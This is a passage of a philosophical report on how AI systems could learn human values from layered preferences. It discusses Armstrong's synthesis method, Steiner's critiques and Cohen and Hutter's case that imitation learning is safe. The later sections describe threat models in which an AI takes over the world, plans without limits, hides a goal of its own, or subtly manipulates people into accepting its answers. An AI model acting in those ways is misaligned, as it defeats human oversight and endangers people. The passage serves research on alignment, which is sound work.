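| Lewis | Level 1 | The fullest possible imaginative acquaintance |
| Railton | Level 1 | Full and vivid information, and no errors of reasoning |
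| Smith, 1989 | Level 0 | Deliberation by the principles of reason |

Every account except Frankfurt's stops at a low level and relies on the conditions to remove mistakes. Bounded depth would also stop at a low level, but without such conditions the mistakes would remain.

### Objections to the adviser

David Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the fully informed adviser may be impossible. His argument runs roughly as follows:

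1. To say which life would be best for someone, the adviser must know what each possible life is like from the inside.
2. For some lives, the only way to know this is to live them.
3. Nobody could live all of them and keep an accurate sense of each, because some experiences change how a person takes in others.
4. So no single adviser could be in a position to compare them all.

A life spent in a closed community, with no idea that people live differently elsewhere, illustrates the third premise. An adviser who has already lived elsewhere can't find out what that life is like. Sobel considered letting the adviser forget each life before starting the next and then recover all the memories at the end. But the adviser would still have to compare very different outlooks from some final point of view, which Sobel saw no reason to trust. He also worried that a fully informed self might see the person's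 actual life as most people see life after a severe brain injury, and conclude that the person would be better off dead.

The second premise holds for some lives more than for others. The man needs only to have tried both videos and books to choose between them. Sobel's argument counts against an adviser who knows everything, but not against modest improvements such as a week of better sleep.

Connie Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, argued that what someone gets out of an experience depends on his character. An impatient man who reads a long novel doesn't learn what it is like to enjoy it patiently. An adviser who could appreciate every possible life would therefore need character traits that exclude one another. If he changed enough to avoid this problem, he would be so unlike the person he advises that the person would have little reason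 to care what he recommended. A defender could reply that people often take advice from others who are unlike them. But they usually do so because they think the adviser knows something, whereas in these theories the adviser's wants are supposed to determine what is good.

David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) starts from the ordinary reason for improving the conditions under which people judge, which is that their judgements are then more likely to be correct. Someone who wants to know the time, for example, prefers a working watch and enough light to read it. This reason applies only when there is an independent fact to get right. Philosophers who hold that a person's idealised attitudes make things valuable deny that there is such a fact about value, so they need a different reason to idealise. Without one, Enoch argued, the ideal conditions look like an ad hoc device for avoiding unwelcome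 results.

Part of the answer is that facts help people get what they already want. Alfred wanted to make a conscious animal happy, and he was failing. But as Carlsmith points out, this covers few of the corrections people hope idealisation will make. Harriet, for example, wants two incompatible things, and she can't work out which to give up from information alone.

A value learner that used people's actual judgements would still face a version of Enoch's objection, even though it wouldn't idealise anybody. If the learner moves from level 0 to level 1 to correct mistakes, somebody has to say what makes the level 0 preference a mistake. If the answer is only that level 1 disagrees with it, we are back to Watson's question of why the higher desire should take priority.

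### Open-ended idealisation

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposes a goal for a very powerful AI system and puts no limit on either levels or conditions. The system would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and had grown up further together. It would act where these extrapolated wishes agreed. People's wishes would also govern how to carry out the extrapolation and interpret its results, so their meta-preferences would help determine the procedure.

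In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he believes it contains the diamond he wants. The diamond is in box B, so a helpful system gives him box B. Extrapolation gets harder the further it goes. Yudkowsky recognised that small differences in the process might lead to very different results, that a person's extrapolated wishes might contradict one another, and that the outcome might be too remote for the present person to understand.

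Carlsmith argues that ignorance doesn't explain all of these difficulties. Suppose a novel that contains no falsehoods regularly turns its readers into egoists, and an altruist learns that it would do the same to him. If his idealisation includes reading the novel, his idealised self is an egoist who thinks it enlightened him; otherwise, he is an altruist who thinks he avoided brainwashing. The order in which people encounter ideas may matter too, so two versions of a person could learn all the same things and end up with different values.

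Someone therefore has to choose the procedure, and Carlsmith considers three possible guides. Facts about the world don't show why a calm state of mind is better than a passionate one, or how much weight to give to consistency. The person's present attitudes may conflict with one another, or he may be wrong about which procedure he ought to trust. His idealised attitudes are no use until someone has decided how to idealise him. The person who results from a procedure could approve of it, but Carlsmith thinks this test is too easy to pass, because a person brainwashed into caring only about paperclips might well approve of the brainwashing.

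More thinking doesn't remove the problem either. Carlsmith imagines defining his values as whatever ten copies of himself would want after a thousand years of thought, with another ten copies checking every step. He then asks why not use a hundred copies, a billion years, or more levels of checking. Wherever he stops, the result could contain a mistake that a longer process would have caught. He concludes that a person can decide how much authority to give his hypothetical selves, but that those selves can't make this decision for him.

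### Is a fixed number of levels any different?

Limiting the depth of reflection avoids some of this. Carlsmith describes a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who prefers incomprehensible patterns of light to a field of happy puppies and can't explain why. A system that stops after two or three ordinary levels of reflection won't produce anyone like that. People could actually reach its verdicts themselves, and they can object if the system reports them wrongly.

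The learner still has to decide when to stop checking, and what it recommends to the man with the videos depends on that decision. He favours the videos at level 0, the book at level 1 and, once he blames his parents for that wish, the videos again at level 2. Suppose that at level 3 he decides that blaming his parents is just late teenage rebellion, and so favours the book again. The learner then recommends videos if it stops at an even-numbered level and books if it stops at an odd-numbered one.

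The number of levels matters exactly when the levels disagree, and choosing it then means deciding which preferences should prevail. An engineer who picks two levels over one has decided that the man's suspicion of his parents should count for more than his wish to read. That is a judgement about how the man should live, even though it may look like a technical setting.

Nearly everyone sides with Harriet's higher-level wish to be rid of her sadism. But if a prison guard pitied his prisoners and wished he were harder, most people would side with his pity, which is at level 0. They seem to judge both cases by what the desires are for, rather than by a general rule that higher levels win, and they would probably give the same verdicts if the levels were reversed.

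The level at which people stop reflecting doesn't settle where a learner should stop. People may stop because they have made a decisive commitment of the kind Frankfurt described, but they may also stop because they are tired or because nobody asked the next question. A learner that records only the last judgement can't distinguish these cases. It would also need evidence of whether the person still has doubts, since two people who stop at the same level could differ in this.

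A limit can be defended more modestly. Carlsmith's difficulty arises for a process whose output is supposed to constitute the truth about someone's values. He notes that it doesn't apply to finding a process that a person would be happy to trust over his present judgement. A designer could offer two levels of reflection as a workable arrangement that people can revise, but then the reasons for it have to come from the people it serves. For the man with the videos, one reason to stop at level 1 might be that he has spent ten years wishing he were a reader, while his theory about his parents lasted a week.

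## How would a system learn values from a finite stack of preferences?

A system that only counts levels treats the man's ten-year wish to read and his week-long theory about his parents alike. One that also records how strongly he holds each preference can tell them apart. Stuart Armstrong's 2019 research agenda relies on such weights. It describes how an AI system could collect one person's preferences and meta-preferences and combine them into a utility function, which gives every possible course of events a number that is higher the more the person prefers it overall.

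Armstrong doesn't fix a highest level. His stack is finite because a short question can draw only so many judgements out of a person.

### Collecting the preferences

The building blocks are what Armstrong calls partial preferences, which are comparisons a person makes inside a small mental model of the world. In a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he gives the example of someone who is going to see a film and would like to bring a friend. Her model contains the film, herself and the friend, who either comes or doesn't. Almost everything else in the universe could change without affecting her judgement.

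Armstrong looks for preferences in mental models because he and Mindermann had proved that behaviour alone can't identify them. What people say can mislead too, but he thinks that people who knowingly lie about what they want still compare the options honestly in their heads. He acknowledges that counting these comparisons as preferences is a normative assumption.

It also brings back the problem from the example of Alice's poker hand, which is that the parts of a brain aren't labeled. Armstrong proposes testing possible labels by what they predict. For example, a pattern of neural activity labeled as hunger should predict that the person will soon eat, and the label is wrong if the pattern predicts sex instead.

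People have few preferences in mind at any one moment, and the man may be thinking only about dinner. *One-step hypothetical preferences* therefore asks what he would think if something like a friend's question, an email or a television in the background briefly drew his attention to a subject. The system would estimate how he would react to each of thousands of questions if it were the first he had met in, say, a week, without putting them to him.

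Armstrong wants the questions to be short so that the system reports the man's preferences rather than creating them. Armstrong (2019) says in *A small example of one-step hypotheticals* that a real questioner could ask one question, or perhaps two, before the person's attitude changed and further answers became tainted. A reader asked in reply whether the earlier answers might be the tainted ones. The challenge is fair, because someone who has thought about a subject for longer may understand it better.

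Short questions also keep the answers simple. *Simple and composite partial preferences* (2019) describes a choice between a human life and a relic. One person might immediately think that no object of merely sentimental value is worth a life, and another that millions have worshipped this relic, so it is worth more than ten lives. Each of them makes a single comparison. If the question prompts a long chain of reasoning, the answer mixes several partial preferences, and the system has to separate them.

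The limit on length doesn't limit the number of levels. "Do you stand by your wish to be a reader?" is a short question at level 2, and a system could write one at level 4, although few people would have a ready answer. In practice, the stack ends at the level where people no longer have quick reactions. This endpoint is more definite than the number of levels people happen to reach unprompted, but it makes the wording of the questions very important.

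In *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* (2018), an earlier version of the proposal, Armstrong imagined a person who had never thought about liposuction. The person would oppose it if the first description he heard began "lazy people can cheat by", and favour it if that description began "efficient people can optimise by". Armstrong proposed averaging over the ways the person might form a view without undue influence from the system. He admitted that he still had to define undue influence, and that the definition was vital.

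There may be no neutral wording. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) review decades of research on how people form preferences and conclude that asking about a preference already influences it. For example, people like a medical treatment better when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even though the odds are the same. An imaginary question doesn't change the man, but the designers still have to choose its wording, or choose which wordings to average.

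### Combining them from the top down

The system weights each partial preference by how strongly the person holds it. It groups similar preferences and extends them to situations the person has never considered, so a fear of being mugged might become a dislike of violence and theft everywhere. Armstrong would give less weight to judgements about very strange situations, because ordinary concepts may no longer apply there. In the interview he imagines people bred to want to be slaves but not to enjoy it. Most of us object to slavery partly because slaves are unwilling, so we don't have a settled view about this case.

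By default, the system adds up preferences about the world in proportion to their weights. Armstrong considers preferences about oneself, such as the wish to believe only what is true, more fragile, so the system protects each of them from losing too much.

Meta-preferences then change the weights. Charlie Steiner summarises the procedure in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's “Research Agenda v0.9”* (2019): the system sorts preferences by level and works from the top down. With three levels above the world, it would go like this:

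1. Combine the preferences at level 3, and use the result to raise or lower the weights at level 2.
2. Combine the level 2 preferences with their new weights, and use the result to adjust level 1.
3. Combine the level 1 preferences in the same way, and use the result to adjust level 0.
4. Add up the level 0 preferences with their final weights to get the utility function.

This only works if each meta-preference refers to preferences at lower levels. If a level 1 preference could change the weight of a level 3 preference, the system would have no level to start from.

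In the agenda, whether a higher-level preference overrides a lower one depends on how strongly the person holds each. Someone may have a vague desire to live up to a formal standard and also love a particular person very much, and the desire shouldn't outweigh the love just because it is about other preferences. In *Learning (meta-)preferences*, where Armstrong stopped the stack at level 3, higher preferences overrode all lower ones because he didn't see how to weigh them against each other.

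This improves on counting levels, but a stronger preference isn't necessarily a better one. If the prison guard feels only faint pity for his prisoners and strongly wants to be hard, the procedure makes him harder. Armstrong accepts results like this. His method removes preferences that depend on false beliefs, but if someone is bigoted or selfish, the utility function will reflect that.

*Synthesising divergent preferences* (2019) favours keeping a preference in a very weak form, rather than eliminating it, even when a meta-preference rejects it. A weak preference makes little difference to most decisions, and the paper notes that most imagined AI catastrophes involve a utility function that is too simple.

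Some meta-preferences concern the method itself. A philosopher may want higher levels to count for more, and many people want their long-term plans to count for more than their desire to eat cake now. *Toy model #6* (2019) includes the use of reason in this category, as one of several ways to settle a conflict between preferences. People don't always change their views when they can't find a flaw in an opposing argument, and Armstrong doesn't think they always should.

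### Preferences that refer to themselves

Some preferences apply to themselves, so they don't fit into an order from top to bottom. "I want a simple moral system" is a simple preference, so if it adds weight to simple preferences, it adds weight to itself. "I want complexity in my values" is also simple, so it could undermine itself by adding weight to complex preferences.

Armstrong's 2018 version deals with this by a formula. Every value *v* starts with a weight *w*(*v*), and any other value *u* can endorse or disown it to a degree *e*(*u*, *v*), which is positive for endorsing and negative for disowning. No value can endorse itself. The system puts all the values in some order and calculates an adjusted weight for each:

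W(*v*) = max(0, *w*(*v*) + Σ W(*u*) · *e*(*u*, *v*))

The sum covers only the values *u* that come earlier in the order. The system then repeats the calculation for every possible order and averages the results. W can't fall below zero, so disowning a preference can remove it but can't reverse it. As Armstrong points out, someone who isn't worried about his weight doesn't therefore want to be fat.

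Suppose a woman wants a simple moral system and also wants to keep all her complicated values. Let both wishes have weight 1, and let each count fully against the other, at −1. If the wish for simplicity comes first, it keeps its weight of 1 and the other falls to 0. If it comes second, the weights are reversed. Averaging over the two orders gives each wish a weight of ½, so neither gains from its place in the order. This method always gives an answer, which was Armstrong's aim, but he offered no deeper reason for it.

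In the agenda, Armstrong set aside preferences that refer to themselves or to each other in a circle as an unsolved problem. He worried more about ordinary contrariness than about logical paradoxes. If a system tells someone what they really want, they may well reject the answer because it comes from a machine. Armstrong suggested letting people help work out the answer so that they would be more likely to accept it. He also raised the possibility that a system with a safe answer might subtly manipulate people into agreeing with it. A commenter objected that anyone who discovered the manipulation would trust the system less.

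Contrariness is hard to fit into any finite stack. Once the man sees the result, his opinion of it is a new preference about everything the system has already combined, so it belongs one level above the top of the stack.

### A worked example

The following example and its numbers are this report's own. For simplicity, each higher level contains preferences only about the level directly below it. The man's desire to spend the evening watching videos has weight 6, and his desire to spend it reading a book has weight 4.

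At level 1, he disowns his desire for videos at strength ½, which cuts its weight from 6 to 3. At level 2, he suspects that he disowns it only because of his parents, so he discounts the disowning by ⅔. This reduces the disowning's strength from ½ to ⅙, and the desire's weight rises to 5. At level 3, he decides that his suspicion was partly rebelliousness and discounts it by ¼. The level 2 discount falls from ⅔ to ½, so the disowning's strength rises to ¼ and the desire's weight falls to 4.5.

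| Highest level counted | Weight of videos | Weight of book | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | Videos |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | Book |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | Videos |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4 | Videos |

If *w* is the starting weight and *s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃ and so on are the strengths at each level, the final weight of the videos is:

*w*(1 − *s*₁(1 − *s*₂(1 − *s*₃ …)))

Multiplying out the brackets gives:

*w* − *ws*₁ + *ws*₁*s*₂ − *ws*₁*s*₂*s*₃ + …

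Each new level adds one term to this sum. The signs alternate, so each correction reverses the direction of the one before. Each term is the previous term multiplied by one more strength, so if all the strengths are between 0 and 1, no correction is larger than the one before. After the videos rise from 3 to 5, the next correction can lower them by at most 2, back to 3. After they fall from 5 to 4.5, the next can raise them by at most 0.5. All later values therefore lie between the two most recent ones.

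The system can therefore stop once two successive levels agree on the recommendation, because no later level can change it. The videos' value is 5 at level 2 and 4.5 at level 3, both above the book's 4, so it will stay above 4 at every later level. The system can stop without finding out how many levels the man has, even if there are infinitely many.

The two levels may never agree, even when the corrections shrink. If every strength is ½, the weight of the videos runs 6, 3, 4.5, 3.75, 4.125 and so on, approaching exactly 4, and the recommendation changes at every level forever. But by level 4 the two options differ by only 0.125, so the man loses very little by getting the wrong one.

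High strengths are a bigger problem. If they are all 1, the man reverses his view completely at each level, so the weight alternates between 6 and 0 and the corrections never shrink. If they are all 0.9, the recommendation keeps changing up to level 11 and settles on the book only at level 12. A real person, limited to Dennett's five or six levels, would run out long before the rule became useful.

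The rule also assumes that higher levels can only remove or restore part of an existing weight. Suppose that at level 4 the man decides he doesn't want to be someone who spends his evenings alone, and so forms a new desire, with weight 8, to spend them with his daughter. The agreement between levels 2 and 3 about the videos puts no limit on this desire, which wasn't present at either level. People often have meta-preferences of this kind. Someone who wants to be more generous, for example, is usually trying to add something to his values. Armstrong's formula allows for this, since endorsement can raise a weight.

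Armstrong's ordering also lets a preference refer to anything at a lower level. At level 4, the man could therefore reject the videos directly, without going through levels 1 to 3, and reduce their weight to zero.

A third kind of failure can happen without any new preference, when the man reconsiders both options. Suppose the videos lead by 6 to 4 at level 0, and at level 1 he disowns half of each desire, so they lead by 3 to 2. At level 2 he takes back what he said against the book but not what he said against the videos. Now the book leads by 4 to 3, although the videos led at both earlier levels. To be safe, the system would have to wait until the lowest weight the videos could still end up with was above the highest weight the book could.

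### The patch view

Steiner gives no formula for the patch view, which works only if people's actual corrections shrink as they do in the example. Most strengths would therefore have to be well below 1. If none was above ½, all levels after level 3 combined could change the weight of the videos by at most 0.375.

The levels can come from different sources, whereas the generator view requires them all to come from the same one. For example, a system might learn level 0 from what the man does in the evenings, and the corrections to level 0 from what he says about himself.

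Steiner suggested getting the corrections by asking a trained model for them. A model that has learned to predict what people write will have some internal representation of "what humans want", because this helps it predict. Asking for "what humans want, if we knew more, thought faster", which borrows Yudkowsky's wording, would activate a different representation. The model would shift its representation of human values in whatever direction it associates with self-improvement. Steiner stresses that it would do this without simulating anybody learning more or thinking faster. He compares this with asking yourself what someone would do if he were a better person. You already have some idea of what better people do, so you don't imagine years of moral development.

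This replaces the series of corrections with a single step, but the step is only as good as the ideas about self-improvement that the model has learned. Many people have written that we should read more and watch less. A model that had learned this might recommend the book to the man, repeating the puritanism he suspects in himself. Steiner also noted that averaging people's views works well enough when they differ slightly, but that the views might cancel out when they conflict strongly.

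Steiner also worried that the model's concepts might be too unlike ours. In his comments on Armstrong's agenda, he argues that a system trained purely to predict people will tend to describe them in finer detail than we do when we talk about values, and will then extend their values to new situations differently than we would. Suppose someone wants to stay healthy. Whether a system understands this as health in general or as a certain state of their organs hardly matters with today's medicine, but it would matter a lot if they could become a cyborg. Steiner also thought that designers might need to simulate how people really reflect on themselves after all, and said he had already discarded several other versions of the patch idea.

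The lottery experiments give only weak evidence about whether corrections shrink. The students in Ohio sided with their rules more often than with their choices, which we would expect if level 2 corrections were small, but the later experiment with "choice assistants" suggests they are not. Also, whether someone drops a rule doesn't show how strongly he disowns it. I expect corrections to shrink for mild regrets about how an evening was spent, and to stay large for people who lose their faith or leave a political movement, since they often come to reject the standards by which they once judged themselves.

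### How much power should meta-preferences have?

Steiner's main objection to the upper levels of Armstrong's scheme is that people are unreliable about them. He writes that "humans often say things about meta-reasoning that would be disastrous if implemented", and that if he didn't already trust an AI system, more meta-reasoning would make him trust it even less. He agrees that Armstrong's scheme needs these steps, but only because it has no single model of the person to keep the results consistent. It relies on many separate answers, each given without memory of the others.

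Steiner also objects more generally to how many parts of Armstrong's scheme are designed by hand. For years, researchers tried to make computers recognise images with hand-designed features, and then much larger models with few such features did better. Steiner suspects that the same will happen in value learning.

The stopping rule limits the damage from unreliable answers only after two levels agree. Suppose the man is in a bad mood at level 3 and rejects his suspicion of his parents entirely, at strength 1 instead of ¼. The videos fall to 3 and the book wins. The same mood at level 4, after levels 2 and 3 have agreed, can't change the recommendation. But this protection disappears if he can add a new preference, and the disastrous statements that worry Steiner may well add one.

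Armstrong shares some of this concern. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he says the most obvious route to disaster is to give some preferences far too much priority. A single meta-preference could do this, for instance a preference that everything serve one simple principle. So he gives the system default methods of combining preferences, and lets meta-preferences change a default only if they specify another method that definitely reaches a result. He also wants the result to stay fairly close to the preferences the person started with, because someone with very different values could approve of those values too.

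In the discussion below *A theory of human values* (2019), another of Armstrong's sketches, a commenter objected that a lot of people have "seemingly terrible meta-preferences". Armstrong replied that in those cases he would give more weight to the preferences than to the meta-preferences, and that he was still working on how to handle people who are confident but ignorant.

This seems sensible, but the system can't work out from the person's own stack when to apply it. Someone with a terrible meta-preference may endorse it at every level of his stack, so the designers would have to use their own values to recognise it as terrible. Armstrong admits that designers may have to override people on questions of method, since few people have thought much about how to combine their preferences. He asks only that designers notice when they do this.

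Even a meta-preference that seems harmless can readmit the long arguments that the one-step questions were supposed to exclude. For example, someone may want to believe any long theory that sounds convincing to him. Armstrong hopes that this preference would cancel itself out, because many incompatible theories can sound convincing. It might, if the system considered them all equally.

### Attempts in practice

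Armstrong tried the method informally on himself in 2020 by ranking the main *Star Wars* films. He found that he had no ranking in mind until he made one, and that he would have made a different one in another mood. He noticed three things that might count as meta-preferences: he didn't want his ranking to go in circles, he preferred criteria he could defend in public, and he wanted to show that *Revenge of the Sith* was a decent film. He failed at the last, because the film lost whenever he compared it directly with one from outside its trilogy. He also wasn't sure whether this wish was a meta-preference or an ordinary preference. If Armstrong, who devised the method, can't confidently sort three of his own attitudes into levels, a system that has to sort millions will make mistakes.

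Other researchers have collected judgements about values from larger groups. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, asked a representative sample of Americans which of two values was wiser in a particular context, rather than which they liked better. A value counted as wiser if it clarified what really mattered about the other, or balanced it with something else important.

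Participants found this hard to judge in the abstract, so the researchers gave each of them three generated stories in which a person moves from one value to another, and asked whether the person had become wiser. A story might follow a parent who starts out wanting obedience and comes to want his child to understand the reasons for rules. The researchers chose stories close to each participant's own concerns. They then drew what they call a moral graph, with the values as points and the judgements as arrows from less wise to wiser.

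The graph contained only one small cycle, meaning a loop in which, for example, A is judged wiser than B, B wiser than C and C wiser than A. This suggests that level 1 judgements from many different people can fit together fairly well. But the researchers wrote the stories to suggest an improvement, so some of the agreement may come from the storytelling. Telling other participants the same stories in reverse could test this. A graph with few arrows also has few chances to form a cycle. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the stories can't guarantee that participants understood "wiser" in the intended sense.

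Every arrow in the graph is at level 1 of the stack, however long a chain the arrows form. If people judge C wiser than B and B wiser than A, each judgement compares values, and neither is about another judgement. To reach level 2, the researchers would have had to ask whether people stood by their ideas of what counts as wiser.

In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) used each person's feedback separately, because combining feedback from many people, as developers commonly do when training AI systems, can drown out minority views. A language model led each user through a conversation in which the user criticised examples of an AI agent's behaviour and thought about the reasons for those criticisms. A second language model then read the whole conversation and used it to score new examples of behaviour on that user's behalf.

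In studies with 30 participants, the method was 9–12% more accurate than a similar method without the reflection, and it needed fewer examples than standard supervised learning. It has no explicit levels or weights. If a user says that he dislikes something and then that he probably shouldn't, the second model has to infer how this affects the score. This is closer to Steiner's preference for large models than to Armstrong's separate steps, and it makes a given score harder to explain.

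With so few participants, the size of the improvement is uncertain. It is also unclear how much of it comes from discovering preferences rather than creating them. Blair and colleagues describe users as constructing their preferences during the conversation, much as Kanwal and Tran would expect. People who have just explained their reasons at length may then judge more consistently with them, which would make them easier to predict whether or not the reasons were good.

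Neither project measured how strongly people's second thoughts counted against their first ones, which the stopping rule needs. A researcher could ask people to divide ten evenings between videos and reading, then ask again after each of three questions, at levels 1, 2 and 3. Answers like 6, 3, 5 and 4.5 evenings of videos would support the patch view, and answers like 6, 0, 6 and 0 would count against it. But if the same people answered all the questions, earlier questions might influence later answers. Using a separate group for each level would avoid this, but the averages could then look steady while individuals were changing their minds completely.

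## Why might a value learner simply copy human judgement?

Armstrong's procedure and Steiner's patches both turn a person's judgements into something he never produced. A system that copied his judgements would need no weights, and its designers wouldn't have to decide how much power to give his meta-preferences. Steiner thought that bounded depth leads to such copying, and that this was enough to rule out bounded depth. But whether it leads to copying depends on what the system does with the judgements it has learned, and some researchers think that copying people is one of the safer things a powerful AI system could do.

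### From bounded depth to imitation

Suppose the man with the videos reflects only up to level 2. A perfect learner can correctly predict what he would judge at levels 0, 1 and 2 in every situation he might be in, but it still needs some way to act on those predictions.

A value learner could simply copy the man's judgement. It would answer questions as he would, and if put in charge of his evenings, it would play videos until midnight and say, when asked, that it wished it didn't want to. Steiner's conclusion applies in full to such a system, because any departure from what the man would say or do counts as an error. He may want others to correct his mistakes, but a faithful copy would accept a correction only when he would, and would ignore good advice whenever he is too stubborn to take it.

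The system could instead treat his judgements as an objective and plan how to achieve it. A chess program could learn one player's opinion of every position and still beat her by looking further ahead than she can. Similarly, a system that knew the man would rather read might discover that leaving his tablet in the kitchen helps him do so, even if he would never have thought of that. *Learning (meta-)preferences*, which stops at level 3 because a longer series might not converge, describes a target of this sort and doesn't require the system to behave like a person.

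Bounded depth therefore implies that a planner copies the man's verdicts exactly, but not his conduct. His mistaken verdicts may do more harm when a planner uses them than when a copy of him does. The copy might never come across an outcome that he would approve of only because he misunderstood it, but a planner that searches for outcomes he approves of could well find one.

The system could also copy the answers a person would give under better conditions, such as after a week of good sleep and with the relevant facts in front of him, rather than what he says at midnight. Once the designers have fixed the conditions, the system still has to match his answers exactly, but this sounds much less absurd when he is at his best. However, nobody has a record of what he would say in conditions he has never been in.

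Steiner's remark is therefore right about a system that behaves as the person does. In the other two cases, it shows only that the system must treat some human judgements as final, which is true of any method with a last level.

### The appeal of a copycat

In *Against mimicry*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a "copycat", an AI system that predicts what its user would do in a situation and does that. Its main advantage is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do", so it won't devise an elaborate plan to take over the world unless its user would in its place. Christiano finds this way of excluding catastrophes exceptionally simple, robust and easy to understand.

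Christiano also answers some obvious objections. It may be unclear what a person would do "in the AI's situation", since people don't have wheels or a network connection. He suggests imagining that the user operates the system by remote control, so that the user's outputs have the same form as the system's. If the user is bad at the task, as most people would be at steering a robot arm by hand, the system can imitate a person helped by a simpler AI system. Predicting a person may also seem a roundabout way to solve a problem, but the predictor can use ordinary planning software to work out which plan the person would follow. Christiano still rejects the copycat, because real machines can't match human performance exactly.

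Copying also avoids the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann found in inferring wants from behaviour. A copycat would play the man's videos even if it modelled him as someone who hates them and always does the worst thing for himself. Its designers need a normative assumption only to decide whom it should copy, and when.

In 2019, Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, suggested copying human judgement on a large scale. He imagined a group of people in a house with a computer. They would respond at the keyboard to images, videos and messages, and a system would learn to respond as they do. Its operators could then run many fast copies. Cohen wanted to know whether enough copies could stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI system, perhaps by monitoring what people do with computers.

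### The argument that imitation won't cause extinction

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend the safety of copying with a short argument. It goes roughly as follows:

1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. If someone did, he would very probably not accept human extinction.
3. An imitation learner that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be a very poor imitation of anybody, and easy to tell from a person.
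4. An advanced imitation learner will probably imitate people well.
5. So it probably won't cause human extinction.

Critics have objected to the first premise because dictators have controlled only countries, so we have no data on what a person would do if he could suddenly control everyone. The objection is fair, but it doesn't affect the second premise, which is enough to cover extinction because even a tyrant usually wants subjects. The argument depends more on the fourth premise, which assumes that the copy is good, including in situations that its training data didn't cover.

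The conclusion also concerns only extinction. It leaves open whether the copies would be kind or wise, or would leave people free. When someone asked how many copies would be enough for Cohen's 2019 idea, he was confident that seven billion would be, with one monitoring each person on Earth. Humanity could survive such an arrangement and still regret it. The man with the videos wants help with his evenings, and an assurance only that his assistant won't kill him gives him very little of that help.

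Cohen and Hutter see a serious danger in systems that plan over the long term and are trained to be as competent as possible, and they want regulators to treat these differently from systems trained to be as human-like as possible. On that view, a value learner that plans to satisfy the judgements it has learned from the man belongs in the dangerous group, even if it learned them by imitation.

### Six objections

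Most of Cohen and Hutter's paper is about six arguments that an imitator might cause extinction. In most of these arguments, some part of the system pursues a goal of its own.

Two of these arguments come from Eliezer Yudkowsky. In 2008, he argued that good prediction requires decisions about what to pay attention to. The part of the system that makes those decisions has accurate prediction as its goal, and it could best achieve this by first taking over the world and using every available computer. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part has no reason to model its actions as affecting the world. None of those actions has ever had a visible effect outside the computation before the computation finished. A model that included such effects would be more complicated and would predict no better.

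Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that a system able to simulate human planning must contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter agree, but point out that working out a plan isn't the same as carrying it out. To predict what a manager will write, part of the system might compute which emails would get a factory built, but Yudkowsky's argument gives no reason to think the system would send them.

Gwern Branwen argues through a short story in which a system that imitates human writing comes to believe that it is in the middle of a story about an AI that takes over the world, and continues the story. Cohen and Hutter answer that human authors can describe a successful takeover but can't write a plan that would work, so an imitation of them can't either.

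Christiano makes the strangest argument, though he thinks only that it may be correct. A predictor that considers every possible explanation of its data might include one in which intelligent beings elsewhere produce the data to influence our world. If it gave this explanation enough weight, it would also predict the mistakes those beings planned to insert at a suitable moment. Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings would have to pick our world from some range of worlds worth influencing, and that it is simpler to suppose the data come directly from a world in that range, with no beings involved.

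The remaining two objections deserve more space, because they apply to the kind of training that AI developers actually use.

### Is perfect planning easier to learn than human planning?

In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), David Krueger described one risk of imitating human decisions. People make decisions partly by planning, so a flexible system that imitates those decisions should learn something close to the human planning process. But it probably won't learn that process exactly, and the one it does learn might aim at something slightly different and adopt dangerous sub-goals, such as gaining resources, because these help with almost any aim.

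Krueger's example is a person who plans only a limited number of steps ahead. A system might learn how this person plans but miss the limit. If it learned from the man with the videos, who plans his evening as far as bedtime, it might plan the next forty years. Learning systems tend to favour simple explanations, and planning without a limit is simpler to describe.

Cohen and Hutter reply that the data would rule this out. No human has behaved like a perfect planner who secures control of the world just to be sure of reaching his goal. Even very thorough people, such as engineers who keep making smaller chips, are easy to distinguish from such a planner. A system could fit the data by assuming that people plan with ordinary human limits in most situations and perfectly in a few, but that theory would be strangely complicated.

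Data can quickly overcome a learner's preference for simpler explanations. Suppose the description of an unlimited planner is 100 bits shorter than an accurate description of the man. A learner that halves an explanation's starting probability for each extra bit initially favours the unlimited planner by 2¹⁰⁰ to 1. If each of the man's actions is half as likely under that explanation as under the accurate one, the two are equally probable after 100 actions. After 200 actions, the odds are 2¹⁰⁰ to 1 in favour of the accurate description.

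The data can distinguish the two explanations only where they predict different behaviour. If the man chooses between a video and a book, an unlimited planner with the same tastes might make the same choice, because neither option brings it any power. Cohen and Hutter's reply therefore needs training data from situations where an unlimited planner would have acted differently from the man.

The argument also applies only if the learner has finished learning. When Cohen made a similar argument in 2019, Krueger thought it was very good, but said he had neural networks in mind, not a learner that weighs every explanation at once. Networks often seem to learn in jumps. A network might first learn to plan in general, and only later learn the shortcuts and limits that make planning human. In between, it would plan capably but not yet much like a person. Whether this matters depends on how capable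 the network is by then and whether anyone uses it before training is complete.

Krueger was quite uncertain how serious the problem is. He noted small mistakes in imitation might be harmless, and designers might be able to restrict the system to explanations that don't involve planning.

This problem is harder to solve when the limit is on depth of reflection. "Reflect twice and then stop" is a longer rule than "keep reflecting", so a learner that favours simplicity may drop the limit here too. In the planning case, the man's later behaviour would correct the mistake. But if he never makes judgements at level 3, he provides almost no evidence that the system is wrong about that level, except perhaps his confusion when someone asks him.

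### Could training produce a hidden planner?

The other objection comes from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues about systems that only appear to share their designers' goals. Their examples concern reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to get a high score. Cohen and Hutter apply the argument to imitation.

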